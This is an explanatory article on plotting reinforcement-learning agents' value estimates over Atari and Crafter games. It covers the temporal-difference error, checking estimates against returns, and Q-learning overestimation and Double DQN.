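# Plotting a game-playing agent's value estimates over the course of a game

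## What a value estimate is and how it is plotted over a game

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Games suit this training because they already supply a score. Many game-playing agents also estimate, at every step, the reward still to come. Researchers plot this estimate over a game alongside screen images, and match its rises and falls to events in the game. They offer the match as evidence that the agent has learned what matters in the game.

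In an early example, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) plotted the estimate over 30 frames of the submarine game Seaquest. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) plotted it over a whole game of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Such plots are easier to make than to interpret, because several things usually change on the screen at once, and a rise that coincides with one change may be a response to another.

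### The quantities behind the plot

At each time step $t$, the agent receives a description of the game, called the state $s_t$. For the Atari agent of Mnih and colleagues, the state was the last four screen images, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The agent then takes an action $a_t$, and the game returns a reward $r_t$ and a new state. In Atari games the reward is the change in score, which is zero on most steps. An episode is one play of the game, from its start to its final step $T$. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

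The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times its face value. (Some authors, Naderi and colleagues among them, give the reward for the action at step $t$ the number $t+1$, because it arrives with the next state. The return comes out the same.)

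The value function is the expected return from a state if the agent goes on playing the policy $\pi$:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$$

The policy is part of the definition. A narrow path beside a pit has a high value for an agent that walks straight and a low value for one that stumbles, though the screen is the same for both. The action value, or Q-value, fixes the next action as well. Written $Q^\pi(s,a)$, it is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on.

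Nobody can compute these expectations exactly except in small games, so researchers train a neural network to approximate them. The network's output for a state is the value estimate. The value curve plots these estimates at each step of the game, and they may be wrong.

The output to plot depends on the agent's design. An actor-critic agent has an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which outputs a single value estimate for each state. The curve shows the critic's output. The agent of Mnih and colleagues was a deep Q-network, which outputs an estimated Q-value for each available action (between 4 and 18 actions, depending on the game). It has no critic, so researchers usually plot the largest Q-value at each step, $\max_a Q(s,a)$.

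A critic estimates the return under the current policy, including any randomness in it, while the largest Q-value estimates the return if the agent takes the best action now and at every later step. Suppose a state has two actions, a fatal one worth 0 and another worth 0.76, and the policy picks the fatal one a tenth of the time. An accurate critic would output 0.68, while the largest Q-value would be 0.76.

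A plot of the maximum Q-value can stay high right up to an agent's death, even when the network has learned that the fatal action is worthless. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a paper on training agents from stored experience, includes a test on LavaCrossing, a small grid game in which stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. In the last state before the agent died in one episode, the network trained for 200,000 steps gave the fatal action a Q-value of −0.007. The largest Q-value in that state was 0.760, because the agent could still have stepped away from the lava.

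### Recording a curve

The procedure is much the same across studies. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, give one of the fuller accounts, from an analysis of deep Q-networks on three Atari games. In outline:

1. Train the agent and freeze the network. No weight changes from here on, so every movement of the curve comes from a change in the state. Naderi and colleagues froze a copy of their network saved after 10 billion training steps.
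2. Let the agent play an episode, and pass each state through the network.
3. At every step, log the observation, the action, the reward, the value estimate and whether the episode has ended. For a Q-network, log the value of every action and not only the largest.
4. Mark the events of interest. Some come straight from the reward log. Others need extra work: Zahavy and colleagues wrote code to extract the player's position, the enemies' positions and the number of lives from the emulator's frames.
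5. Plot the estimates against the step number, and keep the frames under the same numbers, so that a reader can go from any point on the curve to the screen at that moment. The viewer that Zahavy and colleagues built has buttons for moving forwards and backwards through the game.

The network computes its estimate before the agent acts, and the reward arrives afterwards, so a log entry with a reward of 1 still contains the high estimate from before the reward, and the fall appears one entry later. Researchers also need to take care when marking events on the plot, because if they look at the curve first and then search the frames near each bump, they will nearly always find something. Listing the events beforehand and marking every instance gives much better evidence, since it also shows the events at which the curve didn't move.

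### Choices that change the picture

Two researchers can draw quite different curves from the same network and the same game, and smoothing is the most visible reason. Raw estimates jitter from step to step. Averaging over neighbouring steps makes the trend easier to see, but it also changes when a rise or fall appears to happen. If the raw estimate falls from 1 to 0 in a single step, an average over the eleven steps centred on each point starts to fall five steps early, so the value seems to drop before the event that caused it. Naderi and colleagues plot the raw and smoothed curves together, which lets readers check for this.

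Frame skipping changes how much playing time each step on the time axis represents. The agent of Mnih and colleagues chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it on the skipped frames. (In Space Invaders they used every third frame, because the blinking lasers became invisible at four.) Atari video runs at 60 frames a second, so the agent made 15 decisions a second, and a reward 100 decisions away was almost seven seconds away. A plotted segment of 30 frames could therefore cover half a second of play if the count includes skipped frames, or two seconds if it does not.

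The plot also depends on whether the agent always took the action it rated highest. Mnih and colleagues evaluated their agents with a random action on one step in twenty. A random move can lower the estimate by putting the agent in danger, even when nothing else in the game has changed. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a browser tool for teaching the subject, addresses this by logging whether each action was random or greedy, meaning the one with the largest Q-value.

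The range and units of the vertical axis can also mislead readers. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 covers half the height of an axis that runs from 0.9 to 1, but is barely visible on one that runs from 0 to 20. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that the same training settings would work for all their games. Value estimates from those agents are therefore measured in discounted scoring events, not game points, and a large reward adds no more to the curve than a small one.

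Plotting only a short stretch of play with one clear event makes the figure easy to read, but it leaves out the other times that event occurred and any rises in the value estimate that had no evident cause. The median episode that Naderi and colleagues collected in Crafter lasted 632 steps, which is long enough for both to happen many times.

### The shape to expect

Discounting alone gives the curve a characteristic shape. Take a game with a single reward of 1 and an agent certain to collect it. The correct value $k$ steps before the reward is $\gamma^k$:

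| Steps until the reward | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward collected | 0 | 0 |

The curve climbs increasingly fast as the reward approaches, then falls to zero as soon as the agent receives it, because the value covers only future rewards and none remain. A fall in a value curve may therefore mean either that the agent has lost something or that it has just received a reward. When a penalty is unavoidable, the curve sinks as the penalty approaches and recovers once it is past.

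The discount factor, γ, determines how early the value estimate starts to rise before a reward. With γ at 0.99, the setting in the Crafter study, a reward 100 steps away adds more than a third of its size to the value, compared with less than 1% when γ is 0.95. A flat curve long before a reward may therefore reflect the discount factor rather than what the agent has learned.

The teaching game in *Q-Learning Lab* is small enough to calculate its values exactly. The agent crosses a grid of 25 cells, losing 0.1 for each ordinary step and receiving 10 for reaching the goal. The best route takes eight steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. Jueng calculated the correct value of the starting cell as 6.38. The values of the next cells on the route, calculated the same way, are 6.82, 7.29, 7.77, 8.29, 8.83, 9.40 and, one step from the goal, 10. After that the episode ends and the value is zero.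 The curve rises along the route because the agent is getting closer to the goal, even though it loses 0.1 on each ordinary step.

Most games have many rewards, and the value is the sum of their discounted contributions. With γ at 0.99 and rewards of 1 due in 20 and 60 steps, the value is 0.82 plus 0.55, or 1.37. It rises to 1.67 when the agent reaches the nearer reward, then drops to 0.68 once the agent has collected it. If rewards arrive steadily and without end, the rise from approaching one reward cancels the drop from collecting another, so the curve can stay flat even while the agent is collecting rewards often. For example, a reward of 1 on every step gives a constant value of 100.

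### Surprise and the temporal-difference error

Since a movement of the curve can mean such different things, it helps to have a second quantity that separates them. It comes from a simple property of the return. The return from now equals the reward now plus the discounted return from the next step, and taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman relation:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})]$$

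A correct value function satisfies this in every state. (Deep Q-networks train towards a version for action values, with the largest Q-value of the next state on the right-hand side.) For a network's estimates, written $\hat V$, the two sides will generally differ on any given step, and the difference is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The error is near zero when the step brought what the estimate already included, positive when it brought more, and negative when it brought less. With γ at 0.99 and a single reward of 1, a few cases show how the error and the value come apart:

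| What happens in one step | Estimate before | Reward | Estimate after | Change in value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A foreseen reward moves from 10 steps away to 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.91 | +0.01 | 0 |
| The agent collects a foreseen reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| An unforeseen reward comes into view, 10 steps away | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| A reward 10 steps away becomes unreachable | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

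The value curve looks almost the same whether the agent collects a reward or loses the chance of one. The error stays at zero in the first case and drops to −0.90 in the second, so it is worth plotting below the value curve. The error also shows when the agent receives an unexpected reward with no further reward to follow. The value estimate is zero before and after such a reward, but the error is 1.

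The network also learns from this error, which is how its estimates come to climb before a reward. Jueng's tool uses the standard update, in which the estimate moves by a fixed fraction of the error, by default 0.3. The first time the agent steps onto the goal, from a cell whose estimates are all still zero, the error is 10 and the estimate for that step rises to 3. When the agent later enters that cell from a neighbour, it gets no goal reward, but the cell now has an estimate of 3. The error is −0.1 + 0.95 × 3, or 2.75, and the neighbour's estimate rises to 0.83. Value spreads backwards from the goal in this way, one cell per visit, until the estimates rise along the whole route.

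The error can be small even when the estimates are wrong. Suppose a network outputs exactly twice the correct value on every step leading up to a reward of 1. Each estimate is consistent with the next, so the error is zero until the reward arrives, when it is −1 because the estimate was 2. The error can also be large when the estimates are correct. If a reward of 1 depends on a coin toss, the correct value beforehand is 0.5, and the error will be +0.5 or −0.5 even if the network outputs exactly that value, because the Bellman relation holds on average and not necessarily in a single episode.

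### A different plot with a similar name

Papers on deep reinforcement learning often include a graph of value over the course of training, which is easy to confuse with a value curve. Mnih and colleagues collected a fixed set of states by playing at random before training began. During training, they computed the largest Q-value in each of those states and plotted the average. This average rose smoothly while the agent's average score fluctuated between measurements, and they used the smooth rise to argue that training was making steady progress.

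That graph shows how the network's estimates for a fixed set of states change over training, in epochs of about half an hour each. A value curve over an episode shows the estimates of a single, unchanging network as the game moves from state to state, and it may cover only a few seconds of play. A rise in the training graph means that the network now outputs higher numbers for the same screens. It doesn't show which events in the game the network responds to.

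### Three claims

Researchers use value curves as evidence that the estimate is accurate, that it responds to the event they name, and that it guides the agent's behaviour. These three claims are independent, and a curve that matches the events on the screen is weaker evidence for each than it looks.

If the network is accurate, the discounted rewards that follow an output of 5 should average about 5. Testing this requires comparing the estimates with the returns that agents then receive. The shape of the curve is not enough, because a network whose estimates are all double the correct values produces a curve that rises and falls in the same places.

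It is hard to attribute a jump in the value estimate to a named event because other features of the game coincide with it. When an agent picks up a key, the key vanishes from the map, an icon appears in the inventory, the agent is in a particular room, and the game is further along. A network that responded to any one of these would produce a jump at the same step. More episodes do not help much if the same features occur together in all of them. Comparing two states that differ in only one feature would help.

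A state-value function does not by itself determine what an agent does. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains when it introduces action values, an agent without them would also need a way to predict which state each action leads to. A deep Q-network does choose its actions by their estimated values, but only the differences between actions matter, so adding 5 to every Q-value would raise the whole curve without changing any greedy move. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimates affect behaviour only through training, when they guide updates to the policy, as Naderi and colleagues describe. Once the network is frozen, the actor chooses moves without using those estimates, so deleting the critic's output before the recorded game would not change the agent's play.

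## Seaquest, Breakout and Pong: the first plots from deep Q-networks

The deep Q-network that Mnih and colleagues trained in 2013 needs four screen images as input because a single image shows where a torpedo is but not which way it is travelling. The researchers gave the network only the images, the rewards, the signal that a game had ended and the set of possible actions, without a list of objects or the rules. The network therefore had to learn any link between its value estimates and the events of a game during training.

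In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers before the oxygen runs out. According to Zahavy and colleagues, an enemy is worth 20 points and a rescued diver 50 at the start, and these can rise to 90 and 1,000 if the player keeps bringing six divers at a time to the surface. Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards in training, counting every positive one as 1, so the value curve cannot show whether an agent would prefer 1,000 points to 20.

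Clipping can explain some odd values, but not all. In Pacman, Zahavy and colleagues found that the network gave lower values to states with a visible bonus box, although the box is worth 100 points and an ordinary brick only 1. They attributed this to clipping, which makes the two rewards equal. But a box worth the same as a brick should still add a little to the value, so something else about those states, perhaps the number of bricks left, must have lowered the estimates.

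### Thirty frames of Seaquest

The 2013 plot covers 30 frames of one game, with screenshots at three moments marked A, B and C. The value jumps after an enemy appears on the left of the screen (A). The agent fires a torpedo, and the value peaks as the torpedo is about to hit (B). The value falls back to roughly its original level after the enemy disappears (C). Mnih and colleagues concluded that their method can "learn how the value function evolves for a reasonably complex sequence of events".

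Discounting accounts for this shape. Before A, the estimate already includes rewards from enemies that the agent will meet later. When an enemy comes into view, a distant reward becomes likely and close. How much it adds to the estimate depends on the time left until the hit. Mnih and colleagues did not state γ in 2013, but with 0.99, the value they reported in 2015, a guaranteed reward of 1 that is 30 decisions away adds 0.74. If the 30 frames include skipped ones, the hit is at most seven or eight decisions away and the reward adds about 0.93. Either way, most of the rise should come at A. Discounting can add at most another 0.26 on the way to B, so a steeper climb would mean that the estimate also reflected a higher chance of a hit once the torpedo was on its way. When the reward arrives, the estimate drops by 1 and returns to the level set by later enemies.

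The fall at C is ambiguous because the curve would have dropped similarly if the enemy had left the screen unharmed. The temporal-difference error would distinguish the two cases, but readers can't calculate it from the plot, which shows only the value and not the reward at each step.

### Anticipating a breakthrough in Breakout

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues extended the agent to 49 Atari games and published two more plots, one from Breakout and one from Pong. They used them to illustrate how the network's learned representations allow it to "accurately predict state and action values". This claim is stronger than the 2013 one because it is about the size of the estimates as well as their rise and fall.

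In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, and the ball destroys bricks in a wall near the top of the screen. A good player digs a tunnel through the wall. The ball can then bounce around above the bricks, clearing one after another without coming back to the paddle. The researchers numbered four points on the value curve:

| Time point | What is happening | Value estimate | Steady scoring rate that would give this value |
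|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The agent is clearing the lowest layer of bricks | About 17 | About 2.5 bricks a second |
| 3 | The ball is about to break through to the top layer | About 21 | About 3 bricks a second |
| 4 | The ball has broken through | Above 23 | About 3.5 bricks a second |

The last column is calculated from the paper's settings. The agent makes 15 decisions a second, and a reward on every decision would give a value of 100, so a value of 17 corresponds to breaking a brick on 17% of decisions.

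According to Mnih and colleagues, each small peak on the curve marks a reward for clearing a brick, and the value rises to 21 in anticipation of the breakthrough. The second explanation fits the numbers well. If breaking through is worth 23, the state nine decisions earlier, about half a second before the ball gets through, is worth 21.

The earlier level of 17 is harder to explain. While the agent is clearing the lowest layer, the ball has to return to the paddle between hits, so 2.5 bricks a second looks too fast. The estimate may already include the breakthrough, since a state worth 23 that is 30 decisions (two seconds) away is worth 17 now. The estimate may also be too high, since Q-learning is known to overestimate values. Readers cannot tell which, because the plot omits the rewards the agent went on to collect.

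### One curve per action in Pong

The Pong plot shows the estimated value of each action separately. The agent controls the paddle on the right and receives 1 for winning a rally and −1 for losing it. At point 1 the ball is moving towards the agent's paddle, and every action has a value of around 0.7. At point 2 the agent starts to move the paddle towards the ball. The value of "up" stays high, while the value of "down" falls to −0.9, because moving down would lose the ball. The agent presses "up" and hits the ball at point 3. The estimate keeps rising until point 4, when the ball reaches the left edge of the screen and the values of all the actions reflect that the agent is about to receive a reward of 1.

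A plot of the largest Q-value alone would have missed the fall at point 2. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that handles such differences in a separate part. They define the advantage of an action as its Q-value minus the value of the state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

At point 1 every advantage is close to zero, because the ball is still far enough away for the agent to correct any mistake. At point 2, if "up" is still worth about 0.7 and the agent plays its best action, the advantage of "down" is about −1.6. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in the racing game Enduro. The part of their network that calculated advantages was sensitive to the screen when a car was immediately in front, and much less so when the road was clear.

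The gap between the two Pong curves is better evidence than a rise in a single curve. The score and the time elapsed are the same whichever action the agent takes. Unless it had memorised the game, a network that tracked only these would not be expected to rate "up" and "down" about equally at point 1 and "up" far higher at point 2. The gap very likely depends on the positions of the ball and the paddle.

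Researchers can also test it. The Q-value of "down" is the reward the agent expects if it presses "down" for one decision (a fifteenth of a second) and then plays as well as possible. A value of −0.9 therefore means that this one mistake is enough to lose the rally. The plot doesn't show whether that is true, because it follows only the game in which the agent pressed "up". To find out, a researcher could save the emulator's state at point 2, press "down" once, and let the agent play on to see whether it misses the ball.

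The value of −0.9 makes sense if this was the last rally of the game. Otherwise, the estimate omitted most of the rewards that would follow. The game normally continues after a lost rally, and a correct value would include the rewards from later rallies. These should add up to a good deal for an agent that wins most of them, and the 2013 agent averaged a score of 20 in Pong, with a best game of 21. But after subtracting 1 for the lost rally, an estimate of −0.9 includes only about 0.1 for later rewards, which is the discounted value of a single win 230 decisions, or 15 seconds, away.

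*Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* later included a similar plot, showing the Q-values of two trained agents playing a competitive ball game. The left player's estimate drops when the ball changes direction. If one player's gain is the other's loss, an event that lowers one estimate should raise the other, which can be checked only when both are plotted.

### What the plots leave out

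All three original plots show short stretches of play that the researchers selected. In Seaquest, the 2013 agent averaged 1,705 points, or about 85 enemies at 20 points each, and the plot shows only one of them. It doesn't show whether the value moved the same way for the others, or what happened when a torpedo missed. The labelled moments also coincide with the bends in the curves, which suggests that the researchers chose which moments to label after seeing the curves. None of the plots includes the returns that followed, so only the shapes of the curves support the claim that the predictions were accurate.

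A control is also missing, in which researchers change the game and check whether the network's output changes as their explanation predicts. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran such a test on the Breakout tunnel, using an actor-critic agent and saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. In an ordinary frame, the map highlighted the tunnel through the bricks, which would fit an agent that had learned to aim at tunnels. They then mirrored the bricks, so that the tunnel was on the other side, and in a second version mirrored the ball and the paddle as well. The new tunnel did not show the same pattern and strength of highlighting in either version, so a tunnel alone was not enough to explain the original map.

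This result does not apply directly to a deep Q-network's value curve, but the same edit would be informative there. The Breakout agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied dug its tunnel on the left. If its value estimate rises only for gaps on that side, the network has learned something narrower than that tunnels are useful.

Studies in this field often lacked controls. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found that only three had more direct experimental support. One claim they cite as impossible to disprove is that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Descriptions of value curves can be just as hard to disprove when they refer to what an agent expects or understands without stating what the curve would have looked like otherwise.

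### Maps of many states

In the 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues looked at the values of many Space Invaders states at once, rather than a single selected event. They recorded two hours of play and used t-SNE to arrange the states on a flat map, placing states close together if they produced similar activity in the network's last hidden layer. They then coloured each state by its value estimate.

Screens full of enemies had high values, and partly cleared screens had lower ones. Nearly empty screens had high values again, which the researchers explained by the new screen of enemies that follows. This pattern separates the number of enemies from the rewards to come, which the Seaquest segment does not. If the network simply gave higher values to screens with more enemies, the nearly empty screens would have had the lowest values.

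Zahavy and colleagues made the same kind of map for Seaquest from 120,000 states. The values were highly correlated with the remaining oxygen and the number of enemies present. Both correlations make sense, because the submarine earns rewards by shooting enemies and oxygen limits how long it can keep shooting. The correlation with enemies also supports the usual interpretation of the 2013 segment, because it holds across many encounters.

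Oxygen is very unlikely to explain that segment, which lasts at most two seconds, because the supply changes little in that time. It would matter much more over a whole game. A researcher who marked only the enemies on a long value curve could easily mistake a slow decline caused by falling oxygen for an effect of the enemies.

The map also shows events that did not affect the value estimate, which a short segment about a successful shot could not have shown. Values were no higher when there was a diver to collect, when a diver was already on board, or shortly before refuelling. This is partly because the agent never collected more than two divers, so it never received the reward for bringing up six, and a correct estimate for this agent would leave that reward out. But a diver on board should still raise the value when oxygen is low, because a submarine that surfaces without one loses a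 life. The network's internal activity differed between states with and without a diver on board, so the network had detected the diver without raising its value estimate.

Even a large map cannot separate features that always occur together in play, but in Breakout an emulator error happened to separate two that normally do. Zahavy and colleagues found that the value rose gradually as the agent dug its tunnel and was highest when the tunnel was complete, which is also when the ball can normally get above the bricks. Because of the error, the ball sometimes passed through before the tunnel was finished, and the network gave those states high values too. A high value therefore doesn't require a finished tunnel, and the ball's ability to reach the space above the bricks seems to matter more.

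They also found that the estimates for the opening states of a game were wrong. A deep Q-network takes four images as input, but at the start of a game there are no earlier images, so the program uses blanks in their place. The first few points of a value curve may reflect these blanks more than anything in the game.

### The score on the screen

Seaquest displays the player's score, which goes up when the agent destroys an enemy, so a network might respond to the digits rather than the enemy. There is a precedent in reward models, a related type of network, which Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained for Atari games in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. Given the screen, a reward model outputs the reward the agent has just received, rather than a value estimate.

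Michaud and colleagues blurred different parts of the screen and measured how much the model's output changed. The ball's position mattered most in Breakout, but the score display mattered most in Seaquest. This is because Seaquest updates the displayed score on the same step as the reward, so the model only has to detect that the digits have changed. Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late to be useful. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout model's output over time stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's output became far noisier.

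A value function has less use for this signal, because the score changes only after the agent has earned the reward. The table shows which parts of the 2013 Seaquest curve a network would reproduce if it responded to a single feature:

| Feature | Rise at A | Peak at B | Fall at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of enemies on the screen | Yes | No | Yes |
| A torpedo close to an enemy | No | Yes | Yes |
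| A change in the displayed score | No | No | Briefly |
| Remaining oxygen | No | No | No |

The fall from a change in the score would be brief, because the network can detect the change for only three decisions, while one of its four images still shows the old score. The score therefore explains the segment as a whole poorly. The number of enemies and the closeness of the torpedo explain it better, since together they would reproduce the entire curve. A network that relied on these two features would give the same plot even if it ignored whether the torpedo was on course to hit. Plotting several near misses would reveal such a network, because its value estimates would still peak.

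Over longer stretches of play, the displayed score becomes a more plausible alternative explanation for a rise in the value estimate. In Breakout the score rises with every brick destroyed, so it indicates how much of the wall is gone. A network could use it to raise its estimate from 17 to 23 without detecting the tunnel. Some evidence suggests that value estimates do depend on the score. Zahavy and colleagues found in saliency maps from several games that the score pixels affected their deep Q-networks' estimates. In Enduro, Wang and colleagues found that the part of their network that estimates the value of a state was sensitive to the score as well as to the road. Neither finding shows how much of a particular rise comes from the score.

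The score can influence the network only if it is part of the input, and the images were prepared differently for the 2013 and 2015 plots. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues shrank each image to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 region that roughly covered the playing area. This removed 26 of the 110 rows, almost a quarter of the image. They did not state which rows, so it is unclear whether the Seaquest network received the score. In the 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues describe shrinking the image to 84 by 84 pixels and mention no crop, so the score stayed in view for the Breakout and Pong networks. Michaud and colleagues prepared their images as in the 2015 paper.

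Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent without the score pixels. Michaud and colleagues came close to doing so when they trained agents on the true rewards with PPO, a common actor-critic method. In Seaquest the agent earned 1,746 points with the score displayed and 934 without it. In Breakout the figures were 360 and 259. Seeing the score may have helped the agents' critics learn better estimates, which may have led to better play. However, two training runs with identical settings can also differ by this much, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison several times before drawing that conclusion.

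## Atari and solved board games: estimates checked against results

To check estimates like those plotted for Seaquest, Breakout and Pong, a researcher can add a second curve showing the return that followed each step. This takes only the log of the episode. The calculation starts at the last step, where the return is simply the final reward, and works backwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Plotting these returns on the same axes as the estimates shows the errors. If the estimate at one step is 17 and the discounted rewards from that step on add up to 12, the estimate was 5 too high for that game.

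The two curves have to measure the same thing. The returns have to be calculated with the discount factor used in training, and with clipped rewards if the agent trained on them. The agent also has to follow the policy that the estimate describes. If the estimate is the largest Q-value, this means making no random moves. If a time limit cuts the episode short, the log lacks the rewards that would have come later. With γ at 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its original size, so dropping the last 500 steps from the comparison removes most of the error.

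### One return is a noisy sample

A value is an expected return, so a correct estimate can still differ from the return in a single game. If a reward of 1 depends on a fair coin toss, the correct estimate before the toss is 0.5, and the overlay shows an error of 0.5 whichever way the coin lands.

To estimate the true value of a state, a researcher can save the emulator at that step, let the agent play on from it many times, and average the returns. The uncertainty of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of replays. In the coin example, the standard error is 0.1 after 25 replays and 0.05 after 100. (When the value is a chance of winning, the same check becomes a count of wins, which tests calibration.)

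The replays only help if they can turn out differently. Many Atari experiments use a deterministic emulator, where an agent that always takes its top-rated action plays the same game every time, so a single return from a state is that state's true value. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) adds randomness with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

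Checking the estimates requires replays even when an episode is long, because neighbouring steps share almost all their future rewards. One lucky reward at step 300 raises the return at every step leading up to it, so it can make the estimates look too low for a hundred steps in a row.

### Constant bias and error that varies

Once the errors are known, their average can hide what matters most for a value curve. Suppose two networks estimate the values of the same three states:

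| | Correct value | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second state | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Third state | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Average error | | +2 | 0 |
| Average size of error | | 2 | 1.33 |

Network A greatly overestimates future reward, but its curve has the right shape. Network B's errors average zero and are typically smaller in size than Network A's, but its curve falls where it should rise. To interpret a curve's rises and falls, a researcher therefore needs to separate the constant part of the error from the part that changes with the state.

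Squared errors divide neatly for this purpose. If $b$ is the average error, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat V(s) - G)^2] = b^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\hat V(s) - V^\pi(s)] + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s)]$$

The first term is the constant bias, the second is the error that varies between states, and the third is the randomness of the returns themselves. No network can remove the third term, which is 0.25 in the coin example even when the estimate is exactly right. A researcher can measure it by replaying from saved states and then subtract it.

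### Why Q-learning overestimates

Deep Q-networks have a bias of their own, which comes from the way they learn. Training moves each estimate towards a target that includes the largest Q-value in the next state:

$$r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

Because Q-values contain errors, the largest Q-value in a state is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. If a state has four actions whose true values are all 0, and each estimate has independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the four averages about 1.03. In one draw, for example, the estimates might be −0.8, 0.3, 1.2 and −0.5, so the maximum is 1.2 although the best action is worth 0. The average maximum rises to 1.54 with ten actions and to 1.82 with the full set of 18 Atari actions.

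van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that the problem does not depend on this kind of noise. Suppose all $m$ actions in a state have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but have an average square of $C$. The largest estimate is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. The reason is that errors which add up to zero, and are not all zero, must include a positive one. With four actions and $C = 1$, the smallest possible excess is 0.58, which occurs when three estimates are 0.58 too high and the fourth is 1.73 too low.

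They also produced overestimation without noise. They fitted a separate curve to each of ten actions, using exact values at a sample of states and leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states for each action. All ten actions had the same true value in each state, but the fitted curves disagreed between the sampled points, and the highest was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible curve passed through every sampled point but overestimated even more in the gaps.

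Training then passes the excess back to earlier states. Suppose the noise in the four-action example persists at every state, and let $B$ be the average bias of a Q-value. Each target includes the bias of the next state plus the excess from taking the maximum, so $B = \gamma(B + 1.03)$. With γ at 0.99, $B$ is about 102. Real training averages out much of the noise, so the bias should be far smaller, but the calculation shows how modest errors at each step can accumulate into a very large bias.

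The excess also depends on how much the choice of action matters. If one of the four actions is still worth 0 but the other three are worth −5, the noise almost never makes a worse action look best, so the largest estimate averages about 0 and the excess of 1.03 disappears. A curve of the largest Q-value could therefore dip when the agent reaches a critical decision, even though its prospects have not changed. A researcher could easily attribute that dip to an enemy that appeared at the same moment.

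### How far the Atari estimates were out

To measure the bias, van Hasselt and colleagues trained deep Q-networks with the settings Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. At intervals during training, they let the agent play for 125,000 steps and averaged the largest Q-value in each state it visited. After training, they ran the agent again and averaged the discounted returns that followed each state. If the network were unbiased, its estimates at the end of training would match those returns.

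The researchers plotted six games, using six training runs for each, and the estimates ended well above the returns. The overestimation was worst in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where they had to use a logarithmic axis to plot the estimates. The scores in both games fell as the estimates rose sharply. In Pong the overestimate was slight, and the agent still played optimally. The researchers found some overestimation in all 49 games they tested.

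Those games include Breakout, so the value of about 17 that Mnih and colleagues plotted while the agent was clearing the lowest layer of bricks is probably too high. It is unclear by how much, because the average error over all the states in a game is weak evidence of the error in any one state. In Pong, for example, the agent slightly overestimates values on average, but its estimate of −0.9 seems too low.

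To remedy this, van Hasselt and colleagues tested Double DQN, which uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. In the four-action example, a second set with fresh noise might be 0.4, −0.9, −0.2 and 0.6. Double DQN chooses the third action because its estimate in the first set is the highest, at 1.2, but values it at −0.2, its estimate in the second set. The noise in the second set did not influence the choice, so the excess averages zero.

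Double DQN only approximates this, because its second set comes from an older copy of the same network. Deep Q-networks already keep such a copy, the target network, to calculate their training targets, and refresh it every 10,000 steps. Double DQN lets the current network choose the action and the target network value it, and leaves everything else as it was. Its estimates came much closer to the returns, and its average scores were higher in most of the games discussed so far:

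| Game | Deep Q-network | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,012 | 15,150 |
| Wizard of Wor | 3,393 | 5,204 |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 7,995 |
| Pong | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 401 | 375 |

The median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. A constant bias would not have affected the agent's choices, so the higher scores suggest that the original errors varied between states or actions. Such errors would also have distorted the shape of the value curves.

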